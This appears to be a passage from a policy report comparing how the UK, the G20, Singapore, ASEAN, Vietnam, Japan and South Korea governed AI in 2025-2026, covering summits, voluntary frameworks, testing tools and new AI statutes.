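The fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, was the first in a developing country. India organised it around people, the planet and progress, and its IT minister reported more than $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure. The declaration drew 88 signatories, the most so far. The United States signed this time, as did China and Britain.

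They had little reason to refuse, because the declaration was not binding and the projects it endorsed, including a charter on spreading access to AI, were voluntary. The United States signed even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

Companies made new promises in New Delhi too, agreeing to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve tests of how models perform in different languages and cultures. These promises set no thresholds and do not commit companies to withholding a model.

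Many governments chose to focus on other subjects because of their position in AI development, not because they rejected the British concern with severe risks. A country with no frontier developer has little influence over how companies train such models, but it has a great deal to lose if its hospitals and businesses cannot afford to use them. India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who has access to frontier models and on what terms, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

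The two agendas also overlap. In the network's joint test, automated marking of AI agents was less reliable in languages such as Hindi and Kiswahili. Better testing in those languages would serve India's aims and make dangerous failures easier to notice.

Governments meanwhile kept the institutes, their network and the scientific report that Bletchley and Seoul had produced, even after the agenda changed. These cost other countries little and committed them to no particular policy. Governments did not keep the shared thresholds, which would have required a policy commitment.

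Observers disagree about whether the largest powers are moving closer together. The GCSP article of July 2026 argued that they were beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks despite their rivalry over chips and trade. A Brookings briefing from the same month is titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Both could be right, because governments can fear the same accident and still refuse to let each other's inspectors in.

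### The G20 endorses existing regulators

The widest international endorsement of the British regulatory model came outside the summit series, in a text that American officials steered. The United States held the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, whose technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that all 20 members had agreed to the outcome.

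In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific rules to new technologies where appropriate, because sector regulators have expertise, enforcement tools and an understanding of context. They want new rules to fill gaps rather than duplicate existing protections. They also want regulators to prefer outcome-based standards, use sandboxes, and consider what is lost by delaying a useful technology. All of these ideas also appear in the 2023 white paper.

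The resemblance does not prove that anyone copied Britain. American agencies have long applied existing statutes to AI, and the OECD had recommended outcome-based approaches since the 2024 revision of its principles. The principles also cover emerging technologies in general, and each member can apply them flexibly, so the EU could accept them without changing the AI Act.

The ministers left out the part of British policy that Bletchley was about. Neither the principles nor the accompanying G20 statement mentions frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of human control. In the statement, ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology and affirmed that consumers would decide which models best met their needs "through free market competition". Competition is a reasonable way to choose between two writing assistants, but it offers no protection to a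 hospital when a stranger attacks its network with a model it never bought.

A White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain proposed using the G20 for a safety agreement.

### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham first described the plan on a visit to the United Nations in September 2026. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China, and the institute's expertise, could make the country an "honest broker". He asked for a single set of global standards on transparency and safety, including access to powerful models.

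On 30 November Burnham gave the proposed agreement a name and four "guardrails". As the Prime Minister's Office worded them, they are broad aims, and they would need very different things from governments:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. This depends on further research into how to control advanced models.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly. Governments could agree on this soonest, with a common form and a deadline.
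- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Somebody would have to give those experts a right to see unreleased models, most of which belong to American companies.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that criminals cannot get hold of it. This combines a hope about the uses of AI with a demand for security, and is the hardest to turn into a test.

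The institute is to publish details of possible international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Britain's first task as president will be to win agreement on such technical standards, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news site's account of a Politico analysis. This is a sensible place to start because ministers at Chapel Hill had already encouraged work on measuring AI and supported outcome-based international standards, so Britain can present its proposals as a continuation of the American text. A standard for testing whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack also does not require a new oversight body.

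Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise. For a government like Kenya's, whose institute has no record of running a model in the network's exercises, this could be more useful than another declaration. British researchers could train its staff and run tests with them. But they could not share their access to unreleased models, because the companies grant it to Britain under their own agreements.

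The prime minister's precedent is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 and then put them into national law. Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the group, helped to bring that about. The comparison suggests that governments can act quickly, but the politics were more favourable then. In 2009 the United States was at the centre of the crisis and wanted stronger rules, and banking supervisors, who had worked together for decades, had a committee ready to write them. G20 leaders also created a new international body, the Financial Stability Board, to monitor the financial system. The United States now opposes that kind of step for AI.

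The four guardrails were only days old in early December, so other powers' earlier actions are the best guide to how they will respond. Hours before Burnham's speech at the United Nations, Donald Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, Koopman reported. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

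Xi's position is almost the same as the core principle of the Manchester Compact, so China may be willing to sign the first guardrail. The third would be harder for it to accept, since it could mean foreign experts examining Chinese models. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on preventing a loss of control but needs both the United States and China to take part.

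The laboratories' position is mixed. Two days before the announcement, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and asked how worried they were. He also planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but it announced no new promises from them. Anthropic had refused early access a few months before, which shows that a company can favour oversight in general and still decline a particular test.

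The G20 works by consensus, so a single member can weaken the compact or block it. At the Paris summit, about 60 countries were able to go ahead without the United States. If the compact failed, Britain could similarly agree standards with whichever governments wanted them, a "coalition of the willing" in the words of the Enikos report's headline. Such a group could require incident reports from any company selling in its markets, and the requirement would have some force if the EU joined. The group would have much less influence over models that American companies train and use internally.

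Using the G20 also changes which countries take part. Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration but are not G20 members, although the African Union is. They will have a more direct voice at the next summit in the original series, which Switzerland is due to host in Geneva in 2027. The G20 leaders meet in Manchester that November. Domestic legislation is waiting on the result, but Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought the prime minister's timetable could still change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

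## Singapore and Southeast Asia: voluntary frameworks and a regional guide

Singapore adopted an approach much like Britain's before Britain did. In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms that use AI. Two months later the government issued a Model AI Governance Framework for companies in every sector, followed by a second edition in January 2020. The first edition came out four years before the British white paper and four months before the OECD adopted its principles, so Singapore is an independent source of the model.

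Like Britain, Singapore has no general AI law and no separate AI regulator. But while DSIT addressed its principles to regulators and left them to work out the details, Singapore's officials told companies directly how to organise their work. A compliance officer can use the Singaporean text without waiting for a regulator to interpret it. The drawback is that the framework makes no regulator responsible for checking whether companies follow it.

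### Three frameworks for three kinds of AI

The 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework covers four subjects: who inside a company is responsible for AI, how much control people keep over its decisions, how the company manages data and models, and how it communicates with customers. A company decides how much control people should keep by estimating how likely a wrong decision is to harm someone and how serious the harm would be. A doctor who uses software to suggest diagnoses should make the final decision. A driver can let a navigation system plan the route and override it when necessary. An online shop can leave product recommendations entirely to software, because a poor suggestion does little harm.

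These examples depend on a company knowing what its software is for, which is less likely with general-purpose models. In May 2024 Singapore published a framework for generative AI with nine parts, including incident reporting, independent testing, security, and ways to show that AI made an image or recording. It borrows an idea from cloud computing, where the provider and the customer are each responsible for the security of what they control. It also suggests that developers disclose their safety measures in a standard form, similar to a food label. The framework therefore covers the developers that British sector regulators find hardest to reach, but compliance is voluntary.

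The third framework, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued in January 2026, covers AI agents. IMDA regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry. According to the digital ministry (MDDI) announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), agents can change a database or make a payment, and staff may trust them too much after a long run of good results.

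Suppose an airline lets an agent handle refunds. Under the framework, the airline would give the agent access to bookings but not payroll, and require a person to approve any refund above a set amount. It would test the agent before launch, restrict it to approved services, tell customers what the agent can do, and train staff to notice its mistakes. In the joint test that Singapore helped lead for the international network of institutes, the better of two agents passed fewer than half its tasks, so limiting an agent's access is safer than relying on it to act correctly.

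Companies can ignore this advice without penalty, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that they remain legally accountable for what their AI agents do.

### How AI Verify turns fairness into a report

Companies that follow voluntary guidance judge for themselves how well they have done so. To make those judgements easier to check, Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022, a testing toolkit that companies run on their own systems, and released it as open-source software in 2023. Companies complete a checklist of what they have done about each of 11 principles, and the software also measures how the model behaves for three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness.

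AI Verify includes a decision tree to help users choose a definition of fairness. A bank that wants to know whether its software for deciding on loans treats women fairly, for example, must first make this choice. It could aim to approve the same share of men and women, or to make mistakes about them equally often.

Suppose the bank wants to check how often its lending model would refuse people who repay. It loads the model and records of past loans into the software, which compares the model's decisions with whether the borrowers repaid. The model would have refused 80 of 1,000 men who repaid their loans (8%) and 140 of 1,000 women who did (14%). So a woman who repays is 1.75 times as likely to be refused as a man who does.

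The bank then answers the checklist's questions, such as how it chose its measure of fairness, and cites documents as evidence. AI Verify combines the figures and the answers in a report that the bank can show to its board, its customers or a regulator.

AI Verify sets no ethical standard, so the bank cannot learn from the report whether a gap of six percentage points is acceptable. Nor does AI Verify guarantee that a system is free of bias. The bank picks the measure and supplies the data, so it could produce a flattering report. Even an honest bank has incomplete data, since nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid. But the report gives an inspector a specific number to question, which the British principle of fairness alone does not.

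The original toolkit suits models that sort or predict, such as the one in this example. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and there is no single correct answer to check its output against, so Singapore has added other tools, including a starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. MDDI says IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing AI agents.

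### Binding law and the financial regulator

No law requires the bank to use AI Verify. The bank's legal duties come from older statutes, as they would in Britain. The Personal Data Protection Act, for instance, limits how companies use personal data, and a large company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore. But the Act does not give people a general right to contest decisions software makes about them.

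Protection against discrimination has been weaker still. Singapore passed its first general law on workplace discrimination only in January 2025, and planned to bring it into force by the end of 2027. If software rejects a woman's job application because of a career break, she therefore has less legal protection in Singapore than in Britain, even though Singapore gives companies more detailed advice.

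Finance receives much closer supervision. On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines on managing AI risk that apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that MAS expects boards and senior managers to set clear limits on the risks they accept and establish who is accountable for those risks. Firms can adapt the guidelines to the scale and nature of their AI use.

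MAS has given firms time to prepare for its guidelines. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and the parts on life cycle controls for AI systems and on firms' capabilities follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS had already published a practical handbook with case studies in March 2026, developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms.

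The guidelines add to the 2018 principles, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* explained when MAS published its draft. The draft made fairness more concrete by asking firms to check how a model performs for different groups of people, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. A bank could do this with a comparison like the one between male and female borrowers. The draft also called for independent checks of high-risk AI.

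The MAS guidelines are detailed, but they are not law. Breaching them is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, but it can affect MAS's overall risk assessment of a firm, according to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*. A bank has good reason to care about that assessment because MAS licenses and supervises it. A retailer has no comparable relationship with IMDA, so it can ignore the general framework much more easily.

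The guidelines make a firm accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, including AI that another company develops or operates, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This settles one of the questions that troubled British banks, but the rule may be difficult to carry out, especially for a small bank with little power to demand changes from a developer. MAS will consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents.

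### The ASEAN guide

Singapore took its framework abroad through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, ranging in wealth from Singapore to Laos and Myanmar. ASEAN works by consensus and does not pass laws for its members, so a regional AI act was unlikely. In February 2024, its digital ministers met in Singapore and endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. The guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability.

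The guide's practical advice and its supplement on generative AI are direct evidence of policy transfer from Singapore to ASEAN. In the guide, ASEAN used the same four headings as Singapore's 2020 framework and the same choice between levels of human control, and added a risk assessment template based on a Singaporean one. The supplement, published in January 2025, closely followed the nine parts of Singapore's 2024 framework.

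In July 2023 Reuters reported that EU officials had held talks with at least ten Asian governments, including those of Singapore and the Philippines, to persuade them to adopt rules like those in the draft AI Act. These included duties to disclose copyrighted training material and to label AI-generated content. The response was lukewarm, and some governments preferred to see how the technology developed.

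In October 2023, Reuters reported that officials had sent a confidential draft of the ASEAN guide to Meta, IBM, Google and other companies for comment. The draft was voluntary, named no unacceptable uses of AI and asked companies to consider cultural differences between countries. Technology executives welcomed it as friendly to business, but this does not prove that the companies changed the text. Singapore's framework, on which the guide was based, had been voluntary since 2019.

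The other ASEAN members could adopt the text with little effort, but would find it harder to match Singapore's capacity. Prabhakar and colleagues report that Singapore has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, so it could help its neighbours build expertise, for instance by training officials to use its testing tools.

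### Malaysia prepares to legislate

Malaysia at first stayed close to the regional approach. In September 2024 it published voluntary national guidelines with seven principles of its own, and in December it opened a National AI Office to coordinate policy. Its existing regulators could act without an AI law. In January 2026, for example, the communications regulator temporarily blocked Grok over the sexualised images that Ofcom was investigating in Britain.

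In 2025 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that his ministry was drafting an AI governance bill and hoped to have it ready by June 2026. Malaysia was therefore planning to legislate little more than a year after it issued its guidelines, whereas Singapore was still adding voluntary frameworks after seven years.

### Vietnam chooses a binding law

In mid-2025, Vietnam passed a principle-based framework for AI as part of a law on the digital technology industry. Within three months, the government had released a draft AI law to replace that framework, according to IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*. The National Assembly passed the new law in December 2025. When it took effect on 1 March 2026, Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system*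 (2026).

Vietnam's law divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the supplier must classify a system and notify the science ministry before anyone uses it. A medium-risk system could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. A high-risk system could seriously harm people or the national interest. It needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements, before deployment and after any major change.

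If a system seriously malfunctions, its developer and supplier must repair, suspend or recall it and notify the authorities, whereas Britain has no such general duty.

In June 2026 Vietnam's government listed 46 high-risk AI systems, 31 of them in transport, including automated traffic signals. The list also covers robots that take part in surgery and software that grants credit on its own, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of ’high-risk’ AI systems* (2026). The same credit software would therefore face quite different rules in Singapore and Vietnam.

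| | Singapore | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | MAS expects the bank to assess and manage the risks in proportion | The supplier notifies the ministry, and the system needs a conformity assessment |
| Software from another company | The bank remains accountable for it | The supplier has its own legal duties; a foreign supplier needs a legal contact point in Vietnam |
| Harm to a customer | The customer relies on existing law | The bank must usually pay compensation even if it followed the rules, and can then seek repayment from others |
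| Breach of the AI rules | No direct penalty, but MAS may take a worse view of the bank | Administrative or criminal penalties |

The compensation rule is valuable because a customer does not have to work out which company in the supply chain made the mistake. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the list of those systems leaves out recruitment. A supermarket's CV tool would probably count as low risk in Vietnam, so its supplier would have to explain the tool to the authorities only if there were signs of harm or a legal violation.

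The EU's AI Act influenced Vietnam's AI law. IAPP calls the law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", and Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* traces many of its concepts to the AI Act. European officials may have failed to change the ASEAN guide, but Vietnam, an ASEAN member, later adopted much of the AI Act's structure. National pride may also have been a motive. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*, a report by the state news agency, contrasts Vietnam with countries that are still "issuing non-binding guidance".

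Vietnam adapted the European structure to its own priorities. Unlike the EU, it does not treat recruitment software as high-risk, but seven entries on its high-risk list concern ethnic and religious affairs, such as software that ranks applications for policy benefits. The law also bans using AI to spread false content that seriously threatens national security or public order. "Important" AI applications in essential sectors must run on national infrastructure, partly so that the state can oversee them. These provisions protect the public but also give the government more control over AI.

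Enforcement has barely begun. High-risk systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in education, healthcare and banking, although regulators can suspend a dangerous one sooner. The law left the details of administrative penalties to later government rules. It is also unclear whether the law replaces the AI provisions in the 2025 framework. Rajah & Tann Asia understood that it does, while Rahmat Lim & Partners wrote that those provisions continue to apply.

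Vietnam's influence over foreign developers will probably be limited too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer and must govern models built elsewhere. Only 22% of the relevant provisions it identified were in binding law. It also discusses the argument that a developer can satisfy different countries by changing its documents without changing the model. A Vietnamese conformity assessment might therefore improve a bank's records and monitoring without making the underlying model safer.

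The guide gave ASEAN members a common vocabulary but left them free to pass binding laws, so Vietnam did not break any commitment to ASEAN by passing its own. The law shares some of the guide's principles. Its opening articles call for AI that is human-centric, protects privacy and remains under human control, according to the English version in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026).

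Vietnam still sees a use for regional principles. At a forum on AI in law-making in August 2026, its deputy prime minister called on ASEAN to develop principles for using AI (Viet Nam News, *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles*, 2026).

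## Japan and South Korea: an AI statute without penalties and one with them

Vietnam's AI law imposes binding duties on companies, but an AI statute can also have almost no effect on them. Japan and South Korea both enacted AI laws in the first half of 2025. Japan's AI Promotion Act contains no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act does, but the government has promised not to impose them before January 2027 except in serious cases.

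### Japan: a law addressed to the government

In its outline of the Act, Japan's Cabinet Office said the government was legislating because the country was lagging behind in developing and using AI and because many citizens were worried about it. In a government survey for 2024, about 27% of people in Japan said they had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. Ministers hoped that a law would reassure people enough to use the technology more.

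Most of the Act concerns the state. Ten of its 28 articles set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to (Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). The Act also requires a national plan for AI and guidelines that follow international norms. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with the government's measures, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes their obligations as limited, and the Act sets no penalty for a company that ignores them.

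The Act's most useful provision for anyone harmed by AI requires the government to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and to consider how to respond. The government can then give companies guidance and advice. Prabhakar and colleagues list information requests and public disclosure as the Act's other tools.

Suppose criminals use a company's voice-cloning service to impersonate people's grandchildren and ask for money. The government could ask the company how it checks its customers, advise it to require consent from anyone whose voice it copies, and publish what it learned. The company could refuse to change anything. If it had also broken privacy or consumer law, the regulator that enforces that law could impose its ordinary penalties.

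Japan's cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the plan's priorities include "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, and the use of AI in science. The plan also strengthens Japan's AI Safety Institute so that it can carry out technical evaluations. Much of the rest is industrial and regional policy.

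Companies turn for practical advice to the AI Guidelines for Business, which Japan's economy and communications ministries published in April 2024. The guidelines contain ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, and give separate advice to developers, providers and business users of AI. Like Singapore's framework, they are voluntary and address companies directly, and the 2025 Act did not make them binding.

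### Why companies follow guidance they could refuse

Japanese ministries have long steered companies through administrative guidance, which consists of official requests with no legal force. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, cooperation with such guidance is voluntary, and officials may not treat a company worse for refusing. But a bank or telecoms company deals with the same ministry for decades over licences, subsidies and future rules, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms.

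A 2024 case shows the power and limits of administrative guidance. LY Corporation runs Line, Japan's most popular messaging app. After hackers obtained about half a million records through a contractor linked to Naver, a South Korean company that part-owned LY, the communications ministry issued administrative guidance twice in two months. LY agreed to separate its systems from Naver's and end much of its outsourcing to Naver. The ministry had also asked for a review of LY's ownership, which caused a diplomatic dispute with South Korea, but Naver kept its stake.

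Foreign AI developers have weaker ties to Japanese ministries, but they still want Japanese customers. Japan's privacy regulator warned OpenAI about its collection of sensitive data as early as June 2023.

So far, ministers have used the AI Promotion Act mainly as a warning. In October 2025, the government asked OpenAI to avoid infringing copyright after its video generator, Sora 2, produced clips resembling famous anime characters. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, suggested that the government could use the Act if OpenAI did not fix the problem voluntarily. In January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to stop Grok from producing sexualised images of real people, and Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI policy, said that legal measures were possible if nothing improved.

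Neither case is strong evidence for the Act. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control over their characters, and X was restricting Grok under pressure from several countries at once. Officials could also have sent both requests without a new law. The Act added an agreed procedure for looking into such cases and a body to take them to, the prime minister's headquarters.

Government purchasing puts firmer pressure on suppliers, because they have to accept the government's terms to win a contract. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency, which runs the government's IT policy, issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer. Before buying a system, officials consider who will use it, what work it will do, whether it will handle confidential or personal data, and whether staff will check its output. High-risk projects go to an expert panel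 for advice, and a checklist sets out what officials should ask of suppliers.

A company selling a ministry a tool that drafts replies to citizens might therefore have to explain how it limits false answers and where it stores data. It may then offer the same version to private customers. But the procurement guideline affects only companies that want to sell to the state, and it would not help a person rejected by a private employer's software.

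Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party does not appear to want a stricter law. A chapter of its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) proposes moving from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust". However, there is little evidence that the present approach works, because companies that quietly follow or ignore official advice leave little public record.

### South Korea: who has duties, and for which AI

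South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, it applies to companies that offer high-impact, generative or high-performance AI, and binds both developers and deployers. Under the Act, a deployer is a company that offers customers a product or service built on AI. A business that only uses such a product in its own work normally counts as a user and has no duties under the Act.

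The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, healthcare, transport, lending and hiring. A company must decide in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm this. If the system qualifies, the company must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. The Act encourages but does not require companies to assess the effects on people's rights.

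In Britain, the employer is the easiest party to hold responsible for the supermarket's recruitment software, and a vendor that only licenses it is hard to hold responsible. The Korean Act instead puts its duties on the vendor, and the supermarket is probably just a user. Even the vendor might escape the stricter rules if a recruiter makes the final choice, because human involvement is a factor in the ministry's guidelines. The rejected applicant would still have some protection under the privacy law, which gives people the right to refuse significant decisions made about them entirely by machine, or to have them explained.

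The transparency duties apply to many more companies. A business must tell people beforehand that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label what generative AI produces. It can use a visible label or an invisible one, such as data hidden in an image file. Cho (2026) explains in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that a business using an invisible label must also tell people at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the content. Realistic fakes must carry a notice that people can clearly recognise.

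High-performance AI is the Korean term for the most advanced models. Developers of these models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and monitor safety incidents. The main test is the amount of computation used to train the model, and AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. The duties apply only if the model also uses advanced technology and poses a broad risk. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that both sets of rules can apply at once if a hospital service runs on such a model.

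A threshold like this is useful because a developer can calculate in advance whether it will cross it. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so a newer model can be more capable than an older one and still fall below the threshold. California's 2025 law uses the same figure, according to Schwab and colleagues, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that figure.

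South Korea's Act shows the EU's influence in its stricter treatment of sensitive uses, its labelling of AI content and its separate rules for advanced models. Large foreign providers such as OpenAI and Google must also name a representative in the country (Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*). Unlike the EU's law, the Act bans no uses of AI and does not require most high-impact systems to pass an assessment before sale.

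Other parts of the Act promote the industry by supporting research, training data, data centres and small firms. A national committee chaired by the president oversees policy, and the Act provides for an AI policy centre, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Amendments in force since 21 July require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and add support for people who have difficulty using AI (Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026)).

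### Small fines, and a year without them

The science ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order a company to correct it. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, a company can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) only if it fails to give the advance notice about AI, is a large foreign company that names no representative, or disobeys a corrective order.

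If a lender has no plan for managing the risks of its high-impact software, the ministry must first find the problem and order the lender to fix it. It can impose a fine only if the lender disobeys. The fine hardly matters to a large company, but an order to suspend a service could cost it far more, so the power to suspend services is probably the Act's main deterrent.

For at least the first year, the ministry is generally deferring both investigations and fines, except where AI causes serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. The ministry still has the legal power to investigate and fine companies, and their duties have applied since January. It had rejected calls to suspend those duties too, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

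Critics regard this as a retreat. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argued that the government had used the enforcement decree, which supplies the Act's details, to delay the Act's consequences and narrow its reach. It also argued that renaming the national committee the National AI Strategy Committee showed a shift from oversight to growth. By contrast, Amazon's cloud business called the first-year emphasis on guidance a reference case for other countries (Shim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Amazon sells AI services in South Korea, so it benefits from gentle enforcement.

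| | Japan: AI Promotion Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mainly the government; businesses that use AI must cooperate with it | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it, including foreign ones |
| What companies must disclose | Nothing routinely, though the government can ask for information | Their use of generative or high-impact AI, labels on AI content, and their safeguards for high-impact AI |
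| Who investigates | The government studies cases of harm; sector regulators enforce their own laws | The science ministry; sector regulators enforce their own laws |
| What follows a breach | Advice and possible publicity | Corrective or suspension orders, then fines of up to 30 million won; mostly on hold until at least January 2027 |

### The first year in South Korea

Few small companies were ready when the Act took effect. In a survey of 101 start-ups presented at the National Assembly that month, only 2% said they had a plan and were preparing to comply, according to the Electronic Times' *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"* (2026). The survey was small and does not show how many start-ups have prepared since.

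Companies' questions to the government are better evidence of where the difficulties lie. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 queries online. Cho reports that 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 concerned high-impact AI, together more than 70% of the total. Many companies could not tell what counts as a "serious" effect on someone's rights. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that people can reasonably disagree about this and that the criteria belong in binding rules rather than ministry notices.

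*사내용 AI까지 규제?* (Busan Ilbo, 2026) reported that the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes in October. Several of them point to real weaknesses in the drafting. The Act defines generative AI as AI that imitates the structure of its input data, a definition that might cover software that only calculates a credit score. It is also unclear whether a company that builds a tool for its own and its subsidiaries' staff has the same duties as one that sells to the public.

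The federation also complains about how the Act treats the supply chain. Suppose a developer sells a general office assistant, and a second company turns it into a service that screens loan applications. The federation wants the second company to be responsible for the new risk. But that company needs to know how the model works, and under the Act, the developer only has to make an effort to tell it. The federation proposes requiring the developer to hand over this information and, in return, dropping the requirement to publish safeguards for high-impact AI online, which would leave the public with less information.

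The government has been slow to provide the missing detail. It published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March and another on the safety of high-performance AI in July, but had adopted neither by late October. It is also revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact, and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest (Seoul Shinmun's *고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026)). The grace period could therefore end before companies know exactly what the ministry expects. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for a longer grace period.

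British banks made a similar complaint about unclear rules, although Britain has no AI law. Making a duty binding does not clarify it, and an unclear duty is, if anything, a bigger problem when it carries a penalty.

Members of the National Assembly disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too weak. Between 22 June and 3 August, they introduced nine bills to amend it, which Ahn (2026) describes in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*. One would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. A third would treat software that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact, which would give employees the protection the Act already gives job applicants. Others would relax the Act, for instance by exempting simple photo editing from the labelling rule.

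By November, members of the current assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous assembly's four years, according to Kim (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*. In response, the National AI Strategy Committee told ministries that month to amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and to clarify current rules for companies instead of adding duties. The main exceptions are defence and national security, which the Basic Act does not cover, and new dangers to life or basic rights that existing law cannot deal with.

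A study group that the ministry ran for about eight months was similarly cautious. Its draft would tidy the Act's terms and keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum (Electronic Times, *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥*, 2026).

### Whether a statute fits the regulator-led model

Japan's Act is compatible with regulator-led governance. It leaves existing regulators and their laws in place and puts into law the work that Britain assigned to its central functions. This could matter, because three years after its white paper the British government still had not fully identified the gaps in existing law. Japan's government has a statutory duty to study cases of harm, and a headquarters in which every ministry has a seat. That duty costs companies nothing, so the usual British objections, that an AI law would burden small firms or become outdated, hardly apply.

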